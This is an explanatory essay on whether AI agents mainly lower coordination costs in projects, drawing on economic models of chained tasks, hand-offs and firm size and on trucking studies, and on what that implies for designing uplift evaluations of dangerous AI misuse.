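# Do AI agents mainly cut coordination costs, and what would that mean for measuring dangerous uplift?

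## The claim and the terms needed to test it

An AI agent is an AI model that plans and acts over many steps with tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, instead of answering one question at a time. Much of the debate about agents concerns which tasks they can do. But a large project also needs coordination, which means dividing up the work, passing results along, catching mistakes and making the pieces fit together. The coordination hypothesis is that agents help mainly with this work. The strongest form of the hypothesis is that agents help less with any one skill than with combining many skills into a finished project.

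The question matters for safety as well as for business. AI developers and governments try to measure how much AI helps people do dangerous things, and many of their tests score one skill at a time. If AI helps mainly by coordinating work across skills, these tests could miss most of its effect.

### Five specialists and one app

A small firm might want to build an app that reminds people on several medicines to take each dose and warns them of bad combinations. Five specialists work on it: a pharmacist, a designer, a programmer, a privacy lawyer and someone who knows the rules for medical devices. The pharmacist writes a rule about kidney function, the designer draws the screen that asks about it, and the programmer turns both into code. Each of these tasks is a step, the smallest unit of work in a project that someone can do and check separately.

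Now suppose that the pharmacist lowers a dose limit in March and the programmer goes on using February's list. The new limit is right and the code matches the list the programmer had, but the app gives dangerous advice. Both people had the skills they needed, but integration failed. Integration means ordering the steps, carrying information between them and recovering from errors so that the whole works. The pharmacist's list reaches the programmer through a hand-off, which is the passing of work from one person or system to another, including the explaining, waiting and checking this takes. Coordination cost is everything the firm spends on dividing work, handing it off, scheduling, supervising and fitting results together, as opposed to doing the steps.

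*Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) takes its definition of coordination from organisation theory, where Thomas Malone and Kevin Crowston described it in 1990 as "managing interdependencies between activities". Activities depend on each other when one needs another's output, when both draw on the same resource, or when they have to happen at related times. The app involves all three kinds of dependence: the code depends on the dosing rules, everyone draws on one budget, and the privacy notice has to be ready on the day of release.

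Malone and Crowston's definition of coordination covers one actor as well as several. A pharmacist who could also design and program might build the app alone, with no hand-offs, but she would still have to keep track of which dose limit was current. So the hypothesis also applies to people working alone, though agents would save them integration work rather than meetings.

### Who comes close to saying it

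The coordination hypothesis has no standard statement. The nearest popular version comes from Sangeet Paul Choudary, who writes about platform businesses. BCG Henderson Institute's *Reshuffle with Sangeet Paul Choudary* summarizes his book as arguing that AI's "true superpower" is new forms of coordination, rather than automation or augmentation. His subject is competition and business strategy.

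In *An Economy of AI Agents*, the economists Hadfield and Koh (2025) write that agents "might dramatically reduce coordination costs", which would let one firm hold a wider set of capabilities. They reason that people are limited in how much information they can pass on and how quickly, whereas artificial agents can exchange it almost instantly, and that designers might build agents with no inclination to shirk. The argument is conditional, and it applies best to agents that deal with other agents, because exchanges that involve people still happen at human speed.

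*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, suggests that agents could reduce the operational friction in a harmful project by coordinating tasks and adapting plans, while the underlying science stays as hard as before. The Forum concludes that capabilities and risks can emerge from the coordination of several systems rather than from any one component. But the brief also says agents could help with instruction, troubleshooting and interpreting technical outputs, which are closer to skills, and it does not rank the two kinds of help. Neither the Forum nor Hadfield and Koh claim that agents "mainly" cut coordination costs, which is the contested part of the hypothesis.

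### Three routes to a lower coordination cost

AI could make each hand-off between people less work. The firm keeps its five specialists, and an agent compares the pharmacist's March list with the code, notices the outdated limit and explains the change to the programmer in terms a programmer uses. This route works best when the knowledge is written down. The agent can pass on less tacit knowledge, which is know-how gained by practice that is hard to write down. For example, the pharmacist may have a feel for which warnings patients ignore but never have put it into words.

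AI could also reduce the number of hand-offs, because one agent does several steps in a row. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes a data scientist whose AI fetches the data, builds the analysis and drafts the report, while she checks only the report. A chain is a run of consecutive steps like this, done by AI with no human check until the last one. In the app firm, a chain might run from the screen design through the code to the test results. This would remove the explaining and waiting between those steps, but also two chances for a person to catch a mistake.

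The remaining route is management. AI may let one person direct work that used to need a manager, or let one manager supervise more people. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, treats AI as capital that reduces the time a manager spends on each worker, down to a minimum needed for consequential decisions. An agent can keep the app's schedule and chase late work, but someone still has to decide whether to release the app with a known gap in its list of drug interactions, and answer for that decision. Farach assumes this minimum and does not measure it, so how much AI can reduce management time is an open question.

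Agents also add coordination work, which has to be subtracted from all three savings. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that groups of agents face the same sorts of problem as human organisations, including how to divide work and coordinate across boundaries. The technology news site CTech describes developers who use one coding agent to plan, another to write and another to review, then spend a surprising amount of their day copying information between them. Choudary himself warns, in CXOTalk's *Why AI Works, But Your Strategy Doesn't*, that a company which automates its functions one by one can end up with teams moving at different speeds and hand-offs that fail. A fair test of the hypothesis therefore has to compare the hours people save in meetings with the hours they spend instructing agents, moving material between them and checking what they produce.

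### Rival explanations and what each predicts

Agents might simply be better at each step. Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School raises this possibility in Microsoft's *Karim Lakhani on how AI is shifting from tool to teammate*, asking whether AI will push the marginal cost of expertise towards zero. On this account, the pharmacist can build the app alone because the agent programs well, and the meetings she avoids are a side effect. Lakhani and his co-authors found that individuals with AI can be as effective as teams without it. We would expect this result whether the AI had cut coordination costs or supplied the missing expertise.

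Another possibility is that agents are cheap, fast labour. The agent works through the night for little money and can try ten versions where the programmer would try one, even though it programs no better than she does and coordinates nothing.

These accounts are hard to separate because one can cause the other. As Demirer and colleagues point out, a chain is worthwhile only if the AI is likely to get every step right. Better performance on steps therefore makes longer chains worthwhile, and longer chains remove hand-offs. To define "mainly", we have to vary one thing at a time. In the first case, each of the five specialists gets an agent that improves only her own step, and every meeting stays in place. In the second, the specialists get an agent that is no better than they are at any step, but it tracks versions, translates between specialists and spots mismatches. The hypothesis is that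 the second kind of agent would do more to get the app finished.

Scores on whole projects can mislead because they can rise sharply without any improvement in coordination. Suppose the app takes 20 steps and each comes out right 90 percent of the time, independently of the others. All 20 come out right in about 12 percent of attempts. If AI raises the rate per step to 95 percent, the success rate for the whole project triples to about 36 percent. To support the hypothesis, a study therefore has to show that projects succeed more often than would be expected from the step scores, because pieces that used to clash now fit or because an agent notices a failed step and has it redone. A larger gain on projects than on steps is not enough.

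Time records may distinguish the two accounts better. Suppose the app takes 100 hours, 60 of them on steps and 40 on coordination. Cheap labour that halves the time on steps leaves 70 hours and raises coordination's share from 40 to 57 percent. An agent that halves coordination time instead leaves 80 hours and lowers the share to 25 percent. This comparison works only if the records include time spent supervising agents.

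| Account | Single-step scores | Whole-project scores | Team size | Time in meetings, for the same team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents mainly cut coordination costs | Change little | Rise by more than the step scores imply | Depends on the route | Falls, in hours and as a share of all work |
| Agents are better at each step | Rise | Rise steeply, roughly as the step scores imply | Falls where an agent replaces a specialist | Falls somewhat, since there is less rework to discuss |
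| Agents are cheaper, faster labour | Quality stays the same; time and money per step fall | Stay the same for one attempt; rise for a fixed budget | Falls for the same output | Same hours, larger share |

Team size is the weakest of these signs, although it is the one people most often notice. A team of n people contains n(n−1)/2 pairs who may need to talk, so 6 people make 15 pairs and 26 people make 325. Nielsen (2026), in *The Mythical Agent-Month*, quotes the software consultant Jason Gorman, who heard of a team of 6 with AI delivering more than a team of 26 and said he would expect that with or without AI. Lower coordination costs also don't always favour small groups, because a firm can respond by using more hand-offs. Klein and Wieczorek (2026), who are founders of a company that sells infrastructure for agents, argue in *The Headless Firm* that savings inside a firm favour larger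 firms, while savings on dealings between firms favour smaller ones. Demirer and colleagues reach a similarly ambiguous conclusion about how broad each person's job becomes.

A project may also be limited by an obstacle that none of the three accounts covers. The obstacle that limits a project is called its binding constraint, and easing any other changes little. If the app must wait nine months for a regulator, neither a better programmer nor a smoother hand-off will bring it to patients much sooner.

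### Uplift and two ways to score it

Uplift is how much more a person or group can achieve with AI than with other available means, such as the internet. If a search engine would have led the pharmacist to the same table of drug interactions, the agent gave her no uplift on that step, however good its answer was. Government evaluators use much the same idea. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes human uplift studies as comparisons with a "status quo" and distinguishes them from question-and-answer tests and from tests of agents on long tasks.

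*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring uplift in harmful uses as a ratio, U = HAI/H, where HAI is the performance of people with AI and H is the performance of people with only conventional tools. A value of 1 means no uplift. If people with conventional tools cannot do the task, H is zero and the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that AI has created a new capability. They also call for a third group in which the AI works alone, because otherwise a person who only relays the model's answer looks like a successful collaborator.

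The term "uplift" is used less consistently than the formula suggests. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), researchers at the think tank RAND count any gain in human performance from access to AI as uplift, the UK's AI safety institute ties the term to harmful tasks carried out by bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for differences between versions of a model. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls the concept poorly defined and therefore hard to measure.

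Developers measure uplift and related capabilities because decisions about release depend on the results. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a "Critical" model needs safeguards even during development. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI explains its concern that models might help people with minimal expertise to recreate biological threats, or help skilled people to create them, although access to laboratories and materials remains a barrier. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 also sets out four risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists human uplift studies among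 the evaluations that the Code calls for.

The results of those evaluations depend on the unit they score. An isolated-task study scores separate steps or questions, each set up for the participant. For the app, the researcher would give the programmer a correct, current list of dose limits and mark the code. The researcher would then have already done the integration, so the result could not show whether an agent would have helped with it. An end-to-end study scores whether a whole project succeeds. The firm would get a brief and a deadline, and the researcher would check whether it produced a working app. Some safety thresholds already have this form. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that a model can count as Critical if it devises and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. End-to-end studies are slow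 and expensive, however, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns that uplift experiments need large samples and that there may be no obvious best choice of task. In the 20-step example, an AI that raises the success rate of each step from 90 to 95 percent has an uplift ratio of 1.06 on isolated tasks and about 2.9 on the whole project. An evaluator can calculate the second ratio from the first if agents only do the steps better, but not if they mainly improve integration, which the step scores do not measure.

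## What economic models say about hand-offs and chains of tasks

Economists studied the cost of coordinating specialists long before AI agents existed. Adam Smith held that the size of the market limits how far people specialise, since a village has too little work for a full-time surgeon. Becker and Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, argued that the cost of coordinating specialists is more often the limit.

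In Becker and Murphy's model, making a product takes a fixed range of tasks, which a team of n identical workers splits equally. In a larger team, each worker has fewer tasks and gets more practice at each, so output per worker, B(n), rises with n. Coordination cost per worker, C(n), also rises, because people have more reason to shirk when each gets a smaller share of the result, any one of them can hold up the others to demand better terms, and miscommunication is more common. At the best team size, another member would add as much to coordination cost per worker as to output per worker, or B′(n) = C′(n). Becker and Murphy give the example of children's doctors, most of whom treat many diseases because parents often don't know what is wrong with a child and would otherwise have to see several specialists to get proper care. Some doctors do specialise in childhood cancer or liver disease,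 because those illnesses take so much knowledge that the extra coordination is worth it.

Suppose, as an illustration, that output per worker grows with the square root of team size and coordination cost per worker grows in proportion to team size. If AI halves the coordination cost, the best team becomes four times as large. In this model, lower coordination costs lead to bigger teams of narrower specialists, the opposite of the popular picture of one person running a company with a group of agents. AI that supplies skill would explain that picture better. Specialising is worthwhile because people get better at what they practise, so if a generalist with AI can do most of what a specialist can, there is less to gain from dividing the work. But this depends on the kind of knowledge. Becker and Murphy think that growth in general knowledge makes specialising more worthwhile, and they note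 that over 75 percent of American doctors had specialised by the time they wrote, compared with perhaps 15 percent in the nineteenth century.

*The Demand for Coordination* disputes even the basic prediction. In its model, broad jobs and frequent communication between colleagues reinforce each other, so easier communication often leaves people less specialised. Firms may also switch abruptly from rigid, narrow jobs to flexible ones. This is one more reason to put little weight on team size as a sign of what an AI did.

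### Cheaper knowledge and cheaper communication

Luis Garicano's 2000 model deals with one kind of coordination, asking for help. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) describes the firms in Garicano's model as practising "management by exception". Less knowledgeable people do the routine work and pass the problems they can't solve to more knowledgeable "solvers", whose time is scarce.

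Suppose each worker meets one problem a day and can solve half of them alone, and a solver needs a tenth of a day to answer a question. She can then support 20 workers, who bring her 10 questions a day. If AI halves the time each question takes, she can support 40. She can also support 40 if her answers take as long as before but AI helps the workers solve three quarters of their problems themselves. The organisation chart looks the same in both cases, but she receives 20 questions a day if AI speeds up communication and 10 if it adds to the workers' knowledge.

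People's choices then widen the difference between the two cases. Workers have less reason to learn when asking is easy, so they pass more decisions up to the solvers, but they settle more themselves when learning is easy. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues later found both effects with earlier technologies, as Farach notes. An AI agent can produce both effects at once, by answering workers' questions directly and by writing up problems so that solvers need less time for them. To find out which effect matters more, it would help to know which problems workers still pass up and how long each takes, rather than how many people report to each manager.

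Ide and Talamàs add AI agents to Garicano's model. All the agents have the same fixed level of knowledge, and firms can run as many as their computing power allows. If the agents can work autonomously and know about as much as the workers, the best human solvers switch to supporting the agents, and some people who used to do routine work become solvers. If the agents know as much as the solvers, some human solvers go back to routine work. Firms reorganise thoroughly in both cases, even though Ide and Talamàs hold the cost of communication fixed. A large reorganisation after firms adopt AI is therefore weak evidence that coordination costs have fallen.

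In the model, AI that can only give advice helps the least knowledgeable people most, while autonomous AI mainly helps the most knowledgeable, who can use it to do their routine work. Total output is higher with autonomous AI. These results concern wages, and applying them to misuse would take more evidence. Still, they are a reason to doubt that a trial in which novices consult a chatbot can show who would gain most from autonomous agents.

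### Why one check can cover several steps

The models so far treat tasks as separate. Demirer and colleagues model production as an ordered series of steps, all of them required, to work out when a firm should let AI run several steps in a row. A person can do a step by hand or have AI attempt it, spending time t per attempt on writing the request and checking the result. Each attempt succeeds with probability q, and the person tries again until one succeeds, so the expected time is t/q.

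In a chain, the person checks only the last step, and the result passes only if the AI gets every step right. The expected time is therefore t/(q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ), where t is the time for one request and the check at the end of the chain, and qᵢ is the probability that the AI gets step i right. Demirer and colleagues give an example with three steps. The last column shows the number a manager would look at first when deciding step by step.

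| Step | Time by hand | Time to request and check one AI attempt | Chance that AI succeeds | Expected time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 0.95 | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 0.3 | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 0.9 | 4.4 |

If each step is assigned separately, a person should do steps 1 and 2 and AI should do step 3, for a total time of 35.4. But if AI does all three in a chain, the expected time is 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6. AI then does step 2, even though a person is about twice as fast at it.

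This works because a chain needs only one check, however long it is. Adding a step lowers the chance that the whole attempt succeeds, but nobody has to do that step by hand or check it separately. Step 2 is worth adding only because it connects step 1 to the rest. Chaining steps 2 and 3 alone would take 14.8 units, compared with 10.4 for doing them separately. But if a person did step 2, step 1 would take 25 units, either in work by hand or in requesting and checking, and the chain avoids both.

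The saving depends on the generous assumptions that the final check catches any mistake made earlier in the chain and that failed attempts use up only the person's time. In the example, the chain succeeds about one time in four, so the person goes through it about four times on average. The assumptions may be fine for a data report, but they are much less plausible when an attempt uses up materials or can't be undone, or when a mistake in the middle doesn't show at the end, as with an outdated dose limit behind a screen that looks right. Demirer and colleagues also consider checks that take longer for longer chains, and find that chaining still saves time as long as the extra checking for a step takes less time than the step would by itself.

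The order of the steps also matters. In another of their examples, a workflow has two steps that AI is fairly good at and two that it is bad at. If the good and bad steps alternate, the fastest plan uses no AI and takes 28 units of time. If the two good steps are next to each other, AI does them as a chain and the total falls to about 24. A test that scored each of the four steps separately would give the same results for both workflows.

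Gains can also come in jumps. Demirer and colleagues model a workflow with a hard step followed by an easy one as AI improves. At first the firm uses no AI, then it uses AI for the easy step. Once the AI's success rate on the hard step reaches roughly 40 percent, it becomes worthwhile to have AI do both steps in a chain. From then on, each improvement in the AI saves more time than it did just before, because it affects both steps. The scores on individual steps rise smoothly through this point, so an evaluator tracking them could miss when people start handing over whole stretches of work.

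### What happens when work passes between people

So far one person has done all the human work. Over a longer period the firm can also redraw its jobs, and this is where hand-offs between people come in. Demirer and colleagues assume that a worker's wage is proportional to all the skill the job requires. The firm's wage bill for one job is then:

(total skill the job requires) × (time for its tasks + time for the hand-off to the next worker)

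A broad job is expensive because the firm pays for every skill the job requires all the time, including the ones the worker isn't using. The paper's example is a professor who wipes the board at a professor's rate of pay. Narrower jobs reduce this expense, but the work changes hands more often, which adds costs of its own. How long a hand-off takes depends on when it happens. A finished design is quick to pass on, but someone who takes over in the middle of an analysis has to reconstruct what the last person was thinking.

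They illustrate this with three tasks that require skills of 3, 1 and 2 and take 1, 2 and 2 units of time. A hand-off after task 1 takes 3 units of time, and one after task 2 takes 0.5.

| Division of the work | Cost without hand-offs | Cost with hand-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Three workers, one task each | 9 | 18.5 |
| One worker for tasks 1 and 2, another for task 3 | 16 | 18 |
| One worker for task 1, another for tasks 2 and 3 | 15 | 24 |
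| One worker for everything | 30 | 30 |

If hand-offs are ignored, full specialisation is by far the cheapest option, at 9. With hand-offs included, it costs 3 × (1 + 3) + 1 × (2 + 0.5) + 2 × 2 = 18.5. Combining the first two jobs costs slightly less, (3 + 1) × (1 + 2 + 0.5) + 2 × 2 = 18, because it avoids the slow hand-off after task 1. This is Becker and Murphy's trade-off again, with a separate cost for each point where the work could change hands.

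In this model, AI can reduce the number of places where a hand-off could happen, because a chain of steps counts as a single task and nobody takes over in the middle of it. In one of the paper's diagrams, seven steps become five tasks, so the possible hand-offs fall from six to four. The time for each hand-off is fixed. Demirer and colleagues write that AI also "plausibly lowers" this time, by summarising what someone did or drafting the accompanying documents, but they leave this effect out of the equations.

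Firms might choose more hand-offs even if hand-off times stay fixed. In the three-task example, suppose that AI takes over task 1, so that the worker who checks it needs a skill of 1 instead of 3, while every time stays the same. Three separate workers now cost 10.5 and the two-worker arrangement costs 11, so the firm goes back to three workers and adds the slow hand-off it had been avoiding. Each hand-off takes as long as before and costs less only because the person doing it earns less, but an observer might conclude that AI had made hand-offs easier. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to record the hours people spend on each hand-off as well as its cost.

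### What the usage data show

Demirer and colleagues tested three predictions about chains of tasks. Their main data come from O*NET, the US database of occupations, which lists about 18,000 tasks in more than 850 occupations. They used Anthropic's records of conversations with Claude to see which tasks people actually use AI for. O*NET doesn't list the tasks in order, so they had a language model, GPT-5-mini, put them in a sensible sequence. They also used a catalogue of 525 business processes whose steps practitioners had put in order. That catalogue has no information on AI use, so they matched each step to the most similar O*NET task and copied that task's AI-use label.

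The first prediction was that steps done by AI would come in runs. They do so more than in shuffled versions of the same data, but the runs average only 1.45 steps in O*NET and 1.16 in the business processes, so most "chains" are a single step.

Demirer and colleagues also expected AI to do a step more often when it does the neighbouring steps. They compared similar tasks across occupations and found that AI was 11 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also did the one just before or just after. Some of this difference arises because certain kinds of work use more AI overall. Within the same family of occupations or the same type of activity, the difference shrank to between 4 and 6 points, and whether AI did tasks two places away made no clear difference. The business processes had too few comparable steps for this test.

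The evidence is mixed on whether AI use is lower when the steps that suit AI are scattered through the workflow. In the business processes, AI use was 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations lower for each standard deviation increase in scatter. In O*NET, the estimates were close to zero and not statistically significant. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the effect shows up only where the order of the steps comes from real records rather than a model's prediction. That explanation is reasonable, but the business-process data have their own weakness because they rely on copied labels. Only 4 percent of the steps in those processes are labeled for AI use, compared with 13 percent in O*NET.

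Demirer and colleagues say these are associations, not causal effects. A run of steps is a chain only if no one checks the work in between, and the data can't show whether anyone did. Someone who asks Claude for help with two neighbouring steps and reads both answers carefully would look the same as someone who skipped the check between them. The part of the model about jobs and hand-offs is still untested, because Demirer and colleagues think firms have had too little time to reorganise. The tests support the idea that a step's neighbours matter, but they don't measure how much coordination AI saves.

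### If each link gets cheaper

Farach starts from the assumption that Demirer and colleagues leave out, which is that AI makes each link between people cheaper. Each worker takes up a share c of a manager's time, so one manager can handle at most 1/c workers. AI lowers that share according to

c = f + (c₀ − f)/(1 + γK)

where c₀ is the share without AI, K is the amount of AI the firm has, γ is how well it works for this purpose and f is the part that AI can't remove. For example, a manager who spends a tenth of her time on each worker can handle 10 people. If AI can't bring that below 2 percent, she can never handle more than 50, however good the AI becomes. If f is zero, there is no limit.

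The size of f therefore matters a great deal, but nobody has measured it. It covers decisions where people can't cheaply try the alternatives before they commit. A software team can have agents build two versions of a feature and compare them, which replaces a judgement with spending on computing. That doesn't work for a decision that is expensive or impossible to reverse. Farach also cites Pan and colleagues' benchmark of such decisions. Models chose correctly 62 percent of the time when the evidence they needed was already there, but only 21 percent when finding it would take substantial further work. These results fit the idea of a limit but, as Farach says, don't give a value for f.

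The two models imply different changes in a firm's records. If Demirer and colleagues are right about the main mechanism, work should change hands at fewer points, and each remaining hand-off should take about as long as before. If Farach is right, managers should spend less time on each worker, mostly by spending less on routine matters. Both could happen together. Having AI complete chains of tasks would let a small group attempt a large project with fewer people, and reducing the time needed to manage each person would let one organiser direct more of them.

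### Will firms grow or shrink?

Economists disagree about how cheaper coordination would affect the size of firms. The disagreement goes back to 1937, when Ronald Coase asked why firms exist at all if people can buy everything they need on the market. He answered that using the market has costs, such as those of finding out prices, negotiating and enforcing contracts. A firm grows as long as organising something internally is cheaper than buying it.

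Hadfield and Koh consider how agents might change firms internally by letting one firm hold a wider set of capabilities. They cite a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which the economy shifts suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones as it becomes cheaper to keep different capabilities in one firm. Large firms could also gain because agents produce data as they work, which a firm can use to improve all its agents at once.

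In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues consider how agents could affect markets. The costs on Coase's list are largely the cost of human time, and agents may be able to do the same work very cheaply. If so, firms would buy some things they now make themselves, and people might attempt projects that used to be too much trouble to organise. But Shahidi and colleagues warn that agents could also create new problems in markets, such as congestion and prices that are harder to compare, and they don't claim to know the net effect.

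Klein and Wieczorek go further and expect small specialised suppliers to replace many large firms, at least in fields where knowledge changes fast. They argue that a shared standard makes integration costs grow more slowly as suppliers are added. If every pair of suppliers needs a separate connection, the number of connections grows roughly with n², where n is the number of suppliers. With a shared standard, each supplier connects once, so the number grows with n. For 20 suppliers, that means 20 connections instead of 190.

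This large saving covers only the connections, and someone still has to check that the combined work is right. Klein and Wieczorek accept that their argument fails unless the cost of checking a task grows more slowly than the number of suppliers involved in it. They also recall an earlier attempt to build business software out of independent services, where two services could use the same name for a piece of data but give it different meanings. Shared standards for agents could have the same problem. They propose testing whether, in a mature system, adding one more supplier costs about the same however many there already are.

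These arguments are more compatible than they look, because savings inside firms and savings between them have opposite effects. None of these papers has data showing which savings are larger. For a small group without much expertise, savings between firms would matter more, since the group could buy work it can't do itself. However, an ordinary business can find open standards, reusable tests and willing suppliers more easily than a group that has to keep its project secret.

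### Multiplying steps and links

Demirer and colleagues build on the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" theory of production, named after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In O-ring production, the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one bad task can ruin otherwise excellent work.

Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb applied the same idea to AI in *O-Ring Automation* (2026). As Demirer and colleagues describe it, automation again comes in lumps, but this time because workers can move their time to other tasks. Suppose a worker divides 10 hours equally between five tasks, and the quality of each task is proportional to the time she spends on it. If a machine takes over one task, she has 2.5 hours for each of the other four instead of 2, and their combined quality rises by a factor of 1.25⁴, or about 2.4. The product would improve even if the machine did its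 task only half as well as she did. The gain for the whole project is much larger than a test of the machine on its own task would suggest, though none of it comes from lower coordination costs.

The O-ring idea also shows what isolated tests leave out. In an example with invented numbers, a project has six steps, and each comes out right half the time. Between them are five links, where someone has to pass on the right information in a form the next step can use, and each link works 60 percent of the time. If all eleven succeed or fail independently and a single failure ruins the project, the chance of success is 0.5⁶ × 0.6⁵, or about 0.12 percent.

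| | Success per step | Success per link | Whole project | Change in whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.12% | – |
| AI improves the steps | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36% | 3.0 times |
| AI improves the links | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.92% | 7.6 times |
| AI improves both | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.8% | 22.7 times |

A study that tests each task in isolation would find no uplift from the AI that improves the links, because every step score stays at 0.5, even though the project is now 7.6 times as likely to succeed. With the AI that improves the steps, the study would find step scores 1.2 times as high, and an evaluator could use that ratio to work out that the project's chance of success has tripled, as in the 20-step example.

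Links matter more than steps in this example only because they improve by 30 percentage points, while the steps improve by 10. If the gains were swapped, raising the links to 0.7 would alone make the project 2.2 times as likely to succeed, and raising the steps to 0.8 would alone make it almost 17 times as likely. A given percentage improvement does slightly more for the steps, since there are six of them and only five links. Whether agents mainly help with coordination therefore depends on how much they improve each in practice, which has to be measured.

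These results also depend on the assumption that steps fail independently. In real projects, failures often have a common cause. One outdated list of dose limits could spoil the code, the screen and the safety tests. When failures cluster, whole projects succeed more often than the product of the step scores, and improving every link helps by less than a factor of 7.6. So a project success rate above that product doesn't prove good coordination, because clustered failures would also produce it.

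People can also fix mistakes, which the example rules out. Suppose the links stay at 0.6, but an agent notices every failed step and has it redone once, with the same chance of success as before. Each step then succeeds 75 percent of the time, and the project becomes about 11 times as likely to succeed. A study that scores only first attempts would not measure this gain, because it comes from noticing failed steps rather than from doing any step better.

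## What happened when computers and networks made coordination cheaper

Economists disagree about whether easier coordination favours large organisations or small ones, but firms and universities have already experienced it several times. Since the 1970s, computers and networks have made it much easier to share information. Many studies of this change treat information technology as a single thing, but a few can separate coordination from the other things computers do.

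### Markets, firms and the size of companies

Buying a part takes more coordination than making it, for the reasons Coase gave, but an outside supplier can usually make it for less because it spreads the cost of its equipment over many customers. *Electronic Markets and Electronic Hierarchies* (Malone, Yates and Benjamin, 1986) predicted that computers would shift business from firms towards markets by lowering coordination costs.

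Suppose making a part costs 100 in production and 10 in coordination, while buying it costs 90 for the part and 25 in coordination. The firm makes the part, because 110 is less than 115. If computers halve both coordination costs, making it costs 105 and buying it costs 102.5, so the firm switches to buying. Computers reduce the cost of both options, but they reduce the cost of buying more because its coordination costs were higher.

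Malone and colleagues expected exceptions for products that are hard to describe or tailored to one customer, where they thought computers would tie a buyer more closely to a single supplier. Their main example of the general shift was airlines, where travel agents' share of bookings rose from 35 to 70 percent with computerised reservation systems, but this is one industry with nothing to compare it to. They also imagined "automated buyers' agents" that would pick flights according to a traveller's own rules.

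In 1994, Erik Brynjolfsson, Malone and colleagues tested the prediction in *Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?* They compared industries' investment in information technology with four measures of firm size, including employees and sales per firm. In industries that invested more, the average firm later became smaller, and the effect was strongest after two to three years. But industry averages can't show whether the firms that bought computers were the ones that shrank. The average also falls when small firms enter an industry for some other reason.

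Later evidence on individual firms points the other way. Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration*, used census data on about 5,000 American firms. Firms that invested more in information technology had higher sales, with smaller and less certain effects on employment, and large firms benefited most. They suggest that software lets a firm copy the routines of its best site to all its other sites. A chain of shops that installs the same stock-control system everywhere could grow in this way even if its meetings took as long as ever. Firm size, like team size, is therefore an unreliable sign of lower coordination costs.

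### Two kinds of truck computer

American trucking provides a cleaner test, because two kinds of on-board computer spread through the industry from the late 1980s, and comparing them shows what coordination features added. Trip recorders logged a truck's speed, hard braking and when its engine was running, and the firm read the data after the truck came home. Managers could use them to check on drivers and diagnose engine trouble, but not to redirect a truck on the road. More advanced systems also reported the truck's location and carried messages between the driver and the dispatcher, who assigns trucks to loads. Without such a system, drivers outside radio range traditionally had to stop and phone in every three or four hours.

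Hubbard (2003), in *Information, Decisions, and Productivity*, made this comparison with US census surveys that covered 35,766 trucks in 1992 and 22,206 in 1997. He estimated how far trucks drove with a load during the periods they were in use. In 1997, trucks with the advanced systems drove about 13 percent more loaded miles than similar trucks without computers, or about five fewer empty or idle hours in a 40-hour week. The coordination features accounted for about 10 percentage points of the gain. The estimate for trip recorders was about 2 percent, too small to distinguish from zero.

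Hubbard found the importance of coordination only after separating how often a truck went out from how well its dispatcher filled it. Total loaded miles alone would have suggested that the gains came from monitoring. Trucks with trip recorders had 7.6 percent more loaded miles than similar trucks without computers, and the advanced systems added no clear further gain. But trucks with trip recorders also went out more often, possibly because they did regular runs.

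Firms chose which trucks to equip, so the equipped trucks may have differed from the others in ways that affected Hubbard's estimates. The estimates barely changed when he accounted for each truck's home state and cargo, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The two computers also had opposite effects on who owned the trucks. A company with goods to move can use its own fleet or hire an outside carrier. Baker and Hubbard (2003), in *Make Versus Buy in Trucking*, used surveys from 1987, 1992 and 1997 to follow 2,773 narrow groups of trucks, such as tankers based in New Jersey that hauled chemicals long distances. If another 20 percent of a group's trucks got trip recorders, the share in companies' own fleets rose by about 2 percentage points more than elsewhere. If 20 percent had the advanced system instead of a trip recorder, outside carriers' share rose by about 3 points.

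| | Trip recorder | Advanced system |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors the driver | Yes | Yes |
| Helps the dispatcher redirect trucks | No | Yes |
| Effect on loaded miles while in use, 1992 | None clear | None clear |
| Effect on loaded miles while in use, 1997 | None clear | About 13% more |
| Effect on ownership | Towards companies' own fleets | Slightly towards outside carriers |

Baker and Hubbard explain the difference by what company fleets and outside carriers each do well. A company often wants its drivers to unload and sort goods as well as drive, and a trip recorder shows how they divide their time. Consistent with this explanation, trip recorders had no clear effect on truck ownership for cargo that drivers rarely handle. Outside carriers gained more from coordination because they depend on finding a load for the return trip, often from another customer.

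To check whether the computers caused the change in ownership, Baker and Hubbard used factors that should affect only the decision to buy a computer, such as how much a truck drives outside its home state. These estimates were too noisy to separate monitoring from coordination, because none of the factors predicted the purchase of trip recorders alone. The overall effect on the industry is also uncertain. In their simpler estimates, on-board computers account for about 1 point of a 2.9-point move towards outside carriers between 1992 and 1997.

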